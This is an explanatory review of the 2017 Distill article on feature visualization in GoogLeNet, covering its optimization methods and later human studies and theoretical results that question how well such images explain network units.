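# Distill's 2017 "Feature Visualization" article and the later evidence on its reliability

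## What the 2017 article claimed and how its images are made

Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, is a technique for studying neural networks that recognize images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, and a program starts from random noise and generates an image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. The image is a clue to what the part detects. If the image fills with stripes, the part probably responds to stripes.

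Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explained in *Feature Visualization* how to get clear images out of this process, and published one for every channel of a well-known image classifier. They also argued that such images can reveal things about a network that photographs don't. The article appeared on November 7, 2017 in Distill, an online machine-learning journal that specialized in interactive articles and no longer takes submissions. Olah was one of its editors. Under Distill's written rules, which came after its earliest articles, editors take no part in reviewing their own papers, and an outside "acting editor" takes charge. The machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow handled the review of this article, and the three authors wrote that they could not have published without him. The article's page links to three anonymous reviews.

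### The network and its parts

The article studies GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, an image classifier that assigns a picture a probability for each category on a fixed list. *Going Deeper With Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015) introduced this 22-layer network. Training on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, set the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns pixels into probabilities.

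Each layer is one stage of processing and holds many filters. A filter passes over the output of the previous layer and computes a number, called an activation, at every position. The activation is higher where the filter's pattern is present. One filter's activations at all positions make up a channel. Olah and his co-authors use "neuron" for a single position in a channel, and often for the whole channel too. They made most of their images for whole channels, called "units" below. The label "mixed4a, unit 143", for example, means channel 143 of the layer called mixed4a.

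In its announcement the same day, *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google Research described how the network's early layers detect edges and later layers use those edges to detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. The Distill article's opening figure, which Koop reproduces in university lecture slides, places edges in layer conv2d0, textures in mixed3a, patterns in mixed4a, parts in mixed4b and mixed4c, and whole objects in mixed4d and mixed4e.

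The article identifies two main lines of work in this field, feature visualization and attribution. Attribution methods try to find which parts of a particular picture mattered to the network. Given a photo that the network labels "dog", an attribution method might highlight the muzzle. Feature visualization is meant to show what a unit responds to in general, and it needs no picture to start from.

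The idea is older than the article. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace it to a 1950s neuroscience experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a certain orientation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, applied the search for a preferred stimulus to artificial networks and coined the name "activation maximization". Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, made it famous as DeepDream, which produces hallucinatory pictures by amplifying whatever a whole layer responds to.

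### What photographs leave open

An easier way to find out what a unit detects is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. These photographs, called the unit's dataset examples, have the advantage of being real images.

A photograph contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit responds strongly to a photo of a bird on a branch, nobody can tell from the photo whether the bird or the branch is responsible. They add that the most informative image may not be in the dataset, and that the nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly, which researchers commonly inspect, may show only one of several things that activate it.

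*Feature Visualization* illustrates the point with four units from mixed4a. Each caption asks which of two readings is right: baseball or stripes (unit 6), animal faces or snouts (unit 240), clouds or fluffiness (unit 453), buildings or sky (unit 492). The photographs suggest the first reading but contain both candidates, since baseballs have stitching, for example, and buildings stand against the sky. The synthetic image suggests the second reading because it contains mostly that candidate.

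### Climbing the gradient

The basic procedure is short. Take an image x of random noise, feed it to the network and read off the activation a(x) of the chosen unit. Calculus then gives the gradient, a list that states for every pixel how much the activation would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, one step is

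xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

where ε sets the size of the step. Training a network relies on the same calculus, but there the weights change while the images stay as they are. Here the weights are frozen and the image changes.

An image can be optimized to maximize one channel, a single position in a channel, or a whole layer, as in DeepDream. It can also be optimized for a category such as "dog", using either the network's raw score for the category or the final probability. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from the raw score. One common explanation is that the easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is to lower the evidence for everything else, though they add that the probability may also be harder to optimize.

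Without added constraints, the procedure fills the image with high-frequency noise that means nothing to a person but strongly activates the unit. Nguyen and colleagues show an example made for the "bell pepper" output of a network called CaffeNet, which classifies the image as a bell pepper even though it looks like static to a person. Tuning the step size does not help. With enough steps, some of the unit's real pattern emerges, but the noise dominates it.

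The architecture is part of the cause. Several of the network's operations shrink the grid of positions by skipping some or merging neighbors, and each of these creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it travels back to the pixels. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the rest. They see a close relation to adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes that a person would consider trivial but that make a classifier give an absurd answer, such as "ostrich" for a school bus.

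### Three ways to keep the noise out

Every practical version of the method therefore restricts the search, which is called regularization. The simplest form subtracts a penalty R(x) from the quantity to maximize, a(x), and the program looks for the image with the highest a(x) − R(x). The article sorts earlier work into three families.

Frequency penalties reduce the noise directly. One method penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. Another blurs the image slightly at every step, which has a similar effect. Both also suppress legitimate fine detail, including edges, because an edge is a sharp difference between neighboring pixels. A bilateral filter, which smooths while preserving edges, reduces this loss somewhat.

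The second family uses random transformations. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after the change can build up. This suppresses noise that depends on the exact alignment of pixels. Even small transformations work well, especially together with a frequency penalty. The article names no specific drawback of this family, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that such transformations, like smoothing, are hand-made constraints that only imitate the local statistics of photographs. An image for "bell pepper" may show scattered pieces of shiny green skin and no whole pepper. It is then hard to tell whether the network never learned the shape of a pepper or whether adding more skin was an easier way to activate the unit.

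Learned priors constrain the image most. They use a second network, trained on real photographs, to model what images look like. In one version, this network is a generator that turns a short code into a realistic picture, and the program searches over codes instead of pixels. Learned priors produce the most photorealistic results, but also the hardest to interpret, because a viewer cannot tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

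Olah and colleagues place these approaches on a spectrum according to how tightly they constrain the search. An unconstrained search produces adversarial noise, while the strictest constraint allows only photographs from the dataset, which brings back the ambiguity of the bird and the branch. Weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but gives images less like the network's real inputs, and strong regularization does the opposite. Because every setting biases the images in some way, the choice matters for any claim that they show what the network "really" responds to.

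### Changing the coordinates of the search

"Feature Visualization" presents preconditioning as probably its biggest technical contribution. The abstract describes the quality of feature visualization images as "often limited by optimization problems that can be solved with standard techniques", and preconditioning is the technique it refers to.

The direction of steepest ascent depends on how distance between images is measured. Suppose the program represents an image by numbers z instead of its pixels x, with x = Tz for some matrix T. A step of gradient ascent on z then changes the image by ε · TTᵀ · ∂a/∂x instead of ε · ∂a/∂x. If T is invertible, every image is still reachable and the activation peaks at the same images, but the search takes a different path and may reach a different peak.

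"Feature Visualization" uses coordinates that remove the correlations typical of photographs. Neighboring pixels in a photo tend to have similar values. A Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine, removes that correlation, and the method scales the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy. The color channels also rise and fall together, so the method measures this correlation in the training set and removes it too. With these coordinates, the images contain much less high-frequency noise from the first steps. They developed faster and, in the article's judgment, looked a lot better, although the article warns that fair comparisons are difficult because each method has its own settings to tune.

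"Feature Visualization" leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that it was very slowly approaching a similar result. But with all other regularization switched off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, as a regularizer would. If preconditioning selects among many possible peaks, the images look clean partly because of the choice of coordinates, but if it only saves time, ordinary gradient ascent would eventually produce similarly clean images.

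Most images in the article come from one recipe, which combines these coordinates with random transformations. The program takes 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step it transforms the image in this order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the border.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
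4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The authors released the code as an open-source library, Lucid.

### One unit, several images

Erhan and colleagues had tried nine random starting points for each unit and found, to their surprise, that most led to roughly the same pattern. They took this as a sign that each unit has one dominant pattern, which a single image can characterize well. Their networks were small and trained on handwritten digits and tiny patches of natural images, and the inference is less safe in a larger classifier. Nguyen and colleagues report that a face unit in CaffeNet responds to both human and lion faces, yet searches that start from different noise often converge on similar images. Agreement between runs may therefore mean only that one kind of image is easiest to reach. In *Multifaceted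 Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already objected that existing techniques assume each neuron detects a single type of feature.

The remedy in the 2017 article is to optimize several images at once and reward them for being different. The measure of difference comes from artistic style transfer, the technique of repainting a photo in the manner of a given painting. For each image, the program computes a table G, known as a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

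Gᵢⱼ = Σ hᵢ(u,v) · hⱼ(u,v)

Here hᵢ(u,v) is the activation of channel i at position (u,v), and the sum runs over all positions. An entry is large when two channels are active in the same places. The table thus records which patterns occur together and drops where in the image they occur. The diversity term then compares the tables of every two different images m and n:

C = − Σ (vec Gₘ · vec Gₙ) / (‖vec Gₘ‖ ‖vec Gₙ‖)

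"Vec" means writing the table as one long list of numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which equals 1 when they have the same proportions. The minus sign makes C rise as the images become less alike, and the program maximizes C together with the unit's activation.

Unit 143 of mixed4a shows how the diversity term helps. The image made without it contains eyes and edges that curve downward, so a viewer might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the term, some of the images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upward, but all of them show fur. "Feature Visualization" therefore concludes that the unit responds mostly to fur texture, and dataset examples broadly support this. One of these examples is a photo of a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

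The example is a good demonstration but slightly awkward for the method, because the standard image alone suggested the wrong answer and "Feature Visualization" used photographs to confirm the right one. The diversity term also has faults. It pushes images to differ, which can introduce unrelated features, such as eyes, and separate the images in unnatural ways. Unit 9 of mixed5a responds to many kinds of balls, but its images do not divide neatly into soccer balls, golf balls and tennis balls, as groups of photographs might.

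Unlike the fur and ball units, unit 55 of mixed4e doesn't match any obvious single concept. Its images show cats, foxes and cars. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The article gives only this example and doesn't count how common such units are, so it establishes little more than that they exist in GoogLeNet. It still concludes from cases like this that single neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

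"Feature Visualization" also considers combinations of neurons. If each neuron's activation is one axis of a space, any combination of neurons is a direction in that space, and a program can generate an image for a direction as easily as for a single neuron. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. Szegedy and others had earlier found random directions just as meaningful as single neurons, while Bau, Zhou and others had found single neurons interpretable more often. The article says that, in its authors' experience, random directions were often interpretable, but less often than single neurons. They admitted to having "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones exist.

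### The causal claim

The article's main argument for synthetic images is that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". This reasoning is sound but limited. A photograph of a baseball may also contain grass and a glove because they often occur together. In a synthetic image, each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation, so there is no reason for anything irrelevant to the unit to appear.

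Optimization strictly separates cause from correlation only when the search is unregularized, and that search returns noise. Everything that makes the images legible also adds something the unit doesn't respond to or removes something it does. "Feature Visualization" places regularization methods on a spectrum, which in effect concedes that the separation is a matter of degree. Nguyen and colleagues later pointed out that an image that maximizes one unit may activate its neighbors even more. An image for "hartebeest", for example, is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike. Such an image shows a cause of the unit's activation but may not show what distinguishes that unit from others.

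"Feature Visualization" supports its claim with well-chosen examples. "Baseball or stripes" is visually persuasive, but the article does not measure how often the synthetic image settles such a question correctly across GoogLeNet's units. It does warn that a single image may show only one facet of what a unit detects, that even real examples can mislead in this way, and that the neuron may be the wrong thing to visualize. Its conclusion says that "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and recommends it as one building block among other tools.

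"Feature Visualization" claims more confidently that diverse images narrow down what activates a neuron closely enough for a person to predict which inputs will activate it, and then check the prediction against dataset examples. In the article, its authors made the predictions and judged the outcome themselves. They knew the network well and had picked the units.

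## Experiments on whether the images help people predict a unit's response

In 2020, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen tested the Distill article's claim about prediction on people who had neither made the images nor picked the units. For *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, they asked participants which of two photographs more strongly activates a unit in GoogLeNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN). They included dataset examples as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did better with these than with feature visualizations.

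### Matching photographs to reference images

Participants sit in a darkened room and look at a screen. One side shows nine reference images that activate the unit strongly, and the other shows nine that activate it as little as possible. In the middle are two new photographs, one from those that activate the unit most and one from those that activate it least. Participants pick the photograph that belongs with the strongly activating images by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records their confidence. There is no time limit, and participants then see the right answer. The experimenters told lay participants that the reference images were a computer program's "favorite" and "non-favorite" images, and asked which of the two photographs was also a favorite.

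Some blocks of trials used synthetic reference images, made with the 2017 code and settings, and others used dataset examples. The two test pictures were always photographs.

Experiment I covered 45 units from nine layers and had ten participants, all familiar with this type of network. Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with dataset examples (±4 and ±2 percentage points, two standard errors). Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples than with synthetic images, and felt more confident.

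Experiment II had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and covered 80 units. It varied the number of reference images and whether participants also saw the weakly activating ones. In a follow-up paper, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues repeated the main comparison online with 260 people and a subset of the original units.

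| Experiment | Reference images per trial | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, 10 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
| Experiment II, 23 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| Experiment II, 23 people | 1 strong | 64% | 73% |
| Online repeat, 260 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 65% | 84% |

Participants predicted responses better with dataset examples than with synthetic images in every experiment. Their accuracy with synthetic images is much less consistent across experiments, so the often-quoted 82% is best read as the top of a range. Borowski and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound because they designed every part of the experiment to get the best performance from participants. They also note that the task measures only one kind of usefulness. Synthetic images might still help with other tasks, such as comparing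 two networks.

Expertise made no significant difference, so inexperience with synthetic images doesn't explain their weaker result. The choice of units also mattered little. Critics had suspected that published images came from unusually clear units, so nine of the units in Experiment I were hand-picked for interpretability, mostly from a selection in the Distill article's appendix. Participants did slightly better on these than on random units. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, but an analysis that pooled the two found a small effect. With nine hand-picked units and ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

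Accuracy varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. For one unit in layer mixed4d, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images, while nine did with dataset examples. For a unit in mixed5b, the pattern was reversed. The experimenters thought units were hard when their reference images varied a lot or matched no human concept, but they also said they were "often surprised" that participants found the right picture.

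The synthetic images activated their units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, which may help explain the gap. They show what drives a unit far beyond the activations that real pictures produce. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization early, at the photographs' activation level, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

### Whether the test favors photographs

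One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as reference images when the test pictures are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a network is to show how it behaves on natural input. They add that supporters of synthetic images had presented it as a strength that these images need not look like photographs, since this lets them show more precisely what a unit responds to.

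The reply is convincing if the goal is only to predict how a unit will respond to photographs. It is less convincing as an objection to the 2017 claim about causes. If a unit responds to baseball stitching but its dataset examples all show grass, a participant who picks the test picture with grass will often be right without having learned anything about stitching. In the two-photograph task, that answer scores as well as one based on a correct understanding of the unit.

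*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a different problem with the task, based on later trials that use the same format. In its example, the weakly activating photographs make it easy to see that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant can solve the trial by grouping similar subjects together, yet would struggle to say what the strongly activating images have in common. Some participants in the original experiments did work by elimination, recognizing the weakly activating test picture and choosing the other one. This probably raised scores, but it can't explain the lead of dataset examples, which were still ahead in the half of Experiment II's conditions where participants saw no weakly activating reference images.

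### Covering part of a picture

After reviewers and audience members asked about causes, Zimmermann and colleagues tested them directly in a follow-up. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit's activation should be able to predict how it changes when part of the picture is covered. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, covering the head should lower its activation far more than covering the grass.

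Each trial starts from a photograph that strongly activates the unit. The participant sees two copies of it, each partly covered by a square of uniform color that is 90 pixels wide, 40% of the picture's width. The experimenters searched all possible positions and placed the square where it lowers the activation most in one copy and least in the other. The participant has to say which copy activates the unit more.

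The study recruited 323 people online and analyzed 50 in each of five groups, after excluding those who failed attention checks. Four groups saw nine strongly activating reference images and the fifth saw none:

- synthetic images
- dataset examples
- a mixture of five dataset examples and four synthetic images
- dataset examples with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the unit
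- no reference images

Participants with synthetic images were right in about 68% of trials (67% in the paper's main text). The other three groups with reference images scored 66% to 67%. The group with no reference images scored 60% and was the only one that differed significantly from the others. The two lead authors also took the test, to estimate the best a person could do, and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

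Simple rules that use no reference images also exceed 60%. Always picking the copy with the main object less covered gets 63%, and so does always picking the copy whose square hides the less varied region. People shown reference images scored only about four or five points higher than these rules.

In this experiment, synthetic images had no advantage over photographs, and mixing the two, as the Distill article had recommended, did not help either. The task should have favored synthetic images if they isolate causes better than photographs do.

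Dataset examples also lost their lead. Both choices in a trial are copies of one photograph, so participants can no longer choose by general resemblance to the reference images. The result is consistent with the suspicion that such resemblance explained part of the dataset examples' earlier success, but it doesn't prove it. All the scores are so close to the 60% baseline that the experiment could have missed a small difference between kinds of image.

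The study covered only 18 units, and a square of fixed size can't follow the outline of whatever activates a unit. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect, so some trials were hard regardless of what the participant had understood.

### Other networks and less extreme pictures

Both papers studied GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the two-photograph task to nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labeled photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

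Networks that were larger or trained on more data were no easier to understand. With dataset examples, participants scored around 80% for all nine networks, and none of the newer ones was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. There were reasons to expect an improvement, since a network with more units might have fewer polysemantic ones, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people.

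The researchers tested synthetic images on seven of the nine networks. They left out the two vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, because there was no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for them. Dataset examples helped people more than synthetic images did for all seven networks. People's scores with synthetic images also tended to be lower for networks that classified pictures more accurately.

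A poor choice of settings could have produced this result, since earlier researchers had tuned the method mainly for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that fixed settings did not carry over to other networks, so they had a program search, for each unit, for the strongest diversity term at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as much as any photograph. This makes the comparison fairer, but other choices in the method still date from work on GoogLeNet and may favor it.

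With synthetic images, participants scored significantly higher on a version of the classifier ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than on the ordinary version, and higher than on every other network except GoogLeNet. A network trained this way responds less to the meaningless patterns that regularization has to suppress, so the optimization is less likely to produce them. Dataset examples were still far more helpful, which suggests that these patterns are only part of the problem.

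In all these trials, the test pictures came from the extreme ends of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how much this affected the results by repeating the task with less extreme pictures, from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. They did this for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on far more data. A picture at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than about 99% of photographs do.

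Accuracy with dataset examples dropped sharply at this first step and kept falling. With synthetic images it fell close to chance, and the researchers did not run the full series with these images because scores were already low in the easy version. The paper shows these results in a bar chart, without exact percentages.

The researchers looked at the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. Moderate activations therefore did not appear to come from a separate group of pictures that the reference images were never meant to represent, which would have made the drop less informative. Units that were easy in the original task were also not reliably easy in the harder ones. High scores on extreme pictures are therefore weak evidence that people can predict a unit's response to the ordinary pictures that make up most of what a network processes.

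### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing every unit of even one network this way is expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a paper from 2024, replaced the participants with a program that compares images by how similar they look. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. For a test picture q, the program computes its average similarity s to each set and takes the difference:

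Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

If q⁺ is the correct choice and q⁻ the wrong one, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α controls how quickly the probability rises as the two pictures become easier to tell apart. The researchers set α using 5% of the units with human scores. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 trials.

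The score's correlation with human results was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. Noise in the human data limits the unit-level correlation to about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

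The researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using dataset examples as reference images. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a smaller check with synthetic images, the scores also reproduced the human ranking of networks, with a correlation of 0.95.

The program measures only how much pictures look alike and has no information about what a unit computes. It still predicts human scores almost as well as the data allow, which suggests that people may also solve the task largely by appearance. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to color. The score peaked after the network's first pass through the training data, then declined while its accuracy kept improving. A high score therefore shows that the pictures that activate a unit most strongly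 are easy to recognize as a group, but not that people understand the unit.

### Tests of newer synthetic images

Most of these results concern the 2017 method, and newer methods do better in some human tests. *VITAL* (2025) introduces one such method and tests it with 58 participants. They rated how well synthetic images matched a given word, rated how well the images matched photographs that activate the same unit, and described images in their own words. VITAL's images did better than those of other methods on all three tasks. But the ratings measure whether an image is recognizable and resembles the photographs, and a person can recognize an image without being able to predict a unit's response. *VITAL* also includes a multiple-choice test based on an earlier protocol, in which its images did best.

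*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the covered-square task again, with 174 participants, to test a newer method called MACO. Participants who saw MACO images were correct significantly more often than those who saw images made with the 2017 method. The weak result for the older images is therefore at least partly due to that method, and better synthetic images can improve people's predictions. But two of the four groups saw versions of MACO images, one saw the 2017 images and one saw no images, so the experiment does not show whether MACO images would help more than dataset examples.

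*Sparks of Explainability* also cautions that testing one neuron at a time may not be advisable. The earlier studies share this limitation because they tested only single channels. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge that their approach assumes a single unit encodes each feature. They argue that participants' better-than-chance scores give this assumption some support, but accept that the network may encode features in other ways.

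## The 2023 paper "Don't trust your eyes" and later attempts at better images

The human experiments measured what people can do with synthetic images, but did not test whether a network processes such an image the way it processes a photograph. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined that question. It circulated as a preprint in 2023 and appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2024. Three of its five authors, Geirhos, Zimmermann and Brendel, had also worked on the Tübingen experiments.

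The researchers first show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images mislead while its behavior on natural images barely changes. They conclude that a regulator, for example, should not rely on these images to audit a network that somebody else trained. The rest of the paper is about networks that nobody has tampered with, as is the case for most networks.

### Following the images through the network

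If a synthetic "cat" image explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in what they call a sanity check, using units in GoogLeNet's last layer. Each of those units stands for one known class, so nobody has to guess what it detects.

For "Don't trust your eyes", the researchers picked ten classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each with the 2017 method. They ran these through the network along with ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. In each layer, they compared the activations from pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and compares the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings agree, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.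 The researchers sampled the comparisons because covering all 1,000 classes in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

A raw correlation is hard to read, because even photographs of unrelated things have something in common. The researchers therefore rescaled it for each layer:

similarity = (s_syn − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_syn is the average correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same class, s_same is the average for two photographs of one class, and s_diff is the average for photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means synthetic cat images resemble cat photographs as much as cat photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means they resemble cat photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

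The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The late rise is unsurprising because the optimization directly increases the activation of a unit in the last layer, and the layers just before it have to supply the input. Geirhos and colleagues add that a high correlation in these late layers does not prove that the network processed both kinds of image in the same way.

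"Don't trust your eyes" acknowledges that a good synthetic image might differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. But the low scores continue into the middle of the network, where a picture of a cat should already activate units that respond to something like paws.

An anonymous reviewer asked whether the images fail simply because they are unlike anything in the training data. The researchers then recalculated the two baselines with photographs from other collections, including NINCO, whose objects belong to no ImageNet class. Photographs of the same class still resembled one another far more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the failure, although synthetic images may be much further from the training data than NINCO is.

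### How far the result reaches

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". That is broader than their evidence, which comes from ten classes in one network. Most of the images in the Distill article show channels in hidden layers, which have no labeled class to compare with. The check did not cover those channels. The researchers acknowledge that other networks might give different results. A later comparison in *Feature Accentuation*, discussed below, again found low correlations for conventional synthetic images, but it used the same network, GoogLeNet.

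The measure may also understate how good an image is. It compares activations position by position, so synthetic images can score lower because they often scatter pieces of an object across the canvas. Photographs of cats also resemble one another partly because they share backgrounds such as sofas and lawns. An image that isolated what the "cat" unit responds to would leave those backgrounds out and score lower as a result. The experiment cannot separate these effects from a real difference in processing.

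Passing the check would not prove much either. The researchers call it a necessary condition and give an example of a misleading image that would pass. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic synthetic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the unit does not respond to the cow. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are natural images. The check is therefore a poor test of the 2017 article's causal claim.

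### What a maximum reveals about a function

The paper's theorems ask whether any improved version of the method could be guaranteed to work. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image x and returns an activation between 0 and 1. Feature visualization, in its ideal form, finds the inputs where f is lowest and highest, along with the values there:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

A user who understands the unit should be able to predict f(x) for a new image. Any method of prediction, whether used by a person or a program, amounts to a rule D that turns Φ(f) into a guess about the whole function. The error is the largest gap between the guess and f(x) over all possible x.

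One rule needs no insight at all. It always answers with the value halfway between f_min and f_max, and it is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem states that for broad classes of functions, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule D and every f in the class, the same class contains a function g with Φ(g) = Φ(f) and

max over x of |g(x) − D(Φ(g))(x)| ≥ (g_max − g_min) / 2

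A small example shows why. Let x be a single number from 0 to 1 instead of an image, and take two functions made of straight segments. Function A passes through (0, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 1). Function B passes through (0, 0), (0.1, 0.9) and (1, 1). Both rise from a minimum of 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so Φ is identical for them. But at x = 0.5, A is 0.5 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.06, while B is 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.94. Someone who knows only the extremes cannot tell which function they have. If they guess that the value at x = 0.5 is 0.5, they are off by 0.44 in both cases, and any other guess is further off for one of the functions. The proof uses a more extreme version of this pair, in which one function stays at its minimum until halfway and the other has reached its maximum by then.

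The paper works through successively stronger assumptions about f:

| What the user knows about f | Can they predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can they tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimizes its expected training error | No | No |
| Its steepness never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
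| It consists of flat or sloping linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upward) | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no rule is guaranteed to work, though particular functions may be predictable. Convexity helps a little. A convex function can't rise above the straight line between two of its points, so the unavoidable error in the theorem falls from half the range to a quarter. A limit on steepness helps when the function has to climb at nearly the steepest allowed rate to get from its minimum to its maximum, because its values in between can then vary little.

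Even for a linear function, knowing the minimum and maximum may not be enough to predict the output at other inputs. An example is f(x₁, x₂) = c + (1 − c)x₁ − c·x₂, where both inputs are between 0 and 1. For any c strictly between 0 and 1, the minimum is 0 at (0, 1) and the maximum is 1 at (1, 0), so the extremes give no information about c. But the value at (1, 1) is 1 − c, which can be anything strictly between 0 and 1.

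The theory favors feature visualization by assuming that the search finds the true extremes, when a real search may stop at a lower peak. But it also sets a strict test, because it measures the error at the worst of all possible inputs, most of which look like static that no user will ever ask about. Users also look at more than one image per unit, but Geirhos and colleagues reply that a handful of images wouldn't change the result, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ greatly elsewhere. The same argument applies to dataset examples.

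### Why people can still beat chance

The theorems don't contradict the earlier experiments, in which people used synthetic images to predict units' responses better than chance. This is because the theorems rule out a guarantee across a whole class of functions, while the participants saw units from one trained network. The participants' task was also easier than the theoretical one, since they chose between two photographs from opposite ends of the activation range.

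In the example above, someone who always assumes that functions rise late will be right about A and badly wrong about B. If training mostly produces functions like A, that assumption will usually be right. Geirhos and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which kind a given unit is. Their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but how often training produces them is an open question. Answering it would require knowing much more about which functions training tends to find.

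The researchers tried once to connect the theory to real units. If simpler functions are easier to understand, people should do better on units whose gradient changes direction less during the optimization. For 84 GoogLeNet units with human scores, they started the optimization from photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients. Smaller angles at the very start correlated with better human scores (rank correlation −0.36). The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure of straightness showed no relationship. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

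"Don't trust your eyes" gives milder practical advice than its title suggests. It describes the images as useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. It recommends always adding other methods, including dataset examples, as Olah and his co-authors had, but warns that someone can manipulate dataset examples too. It also asks anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run the sanity check on it.

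### Fixing the strength of each frequency

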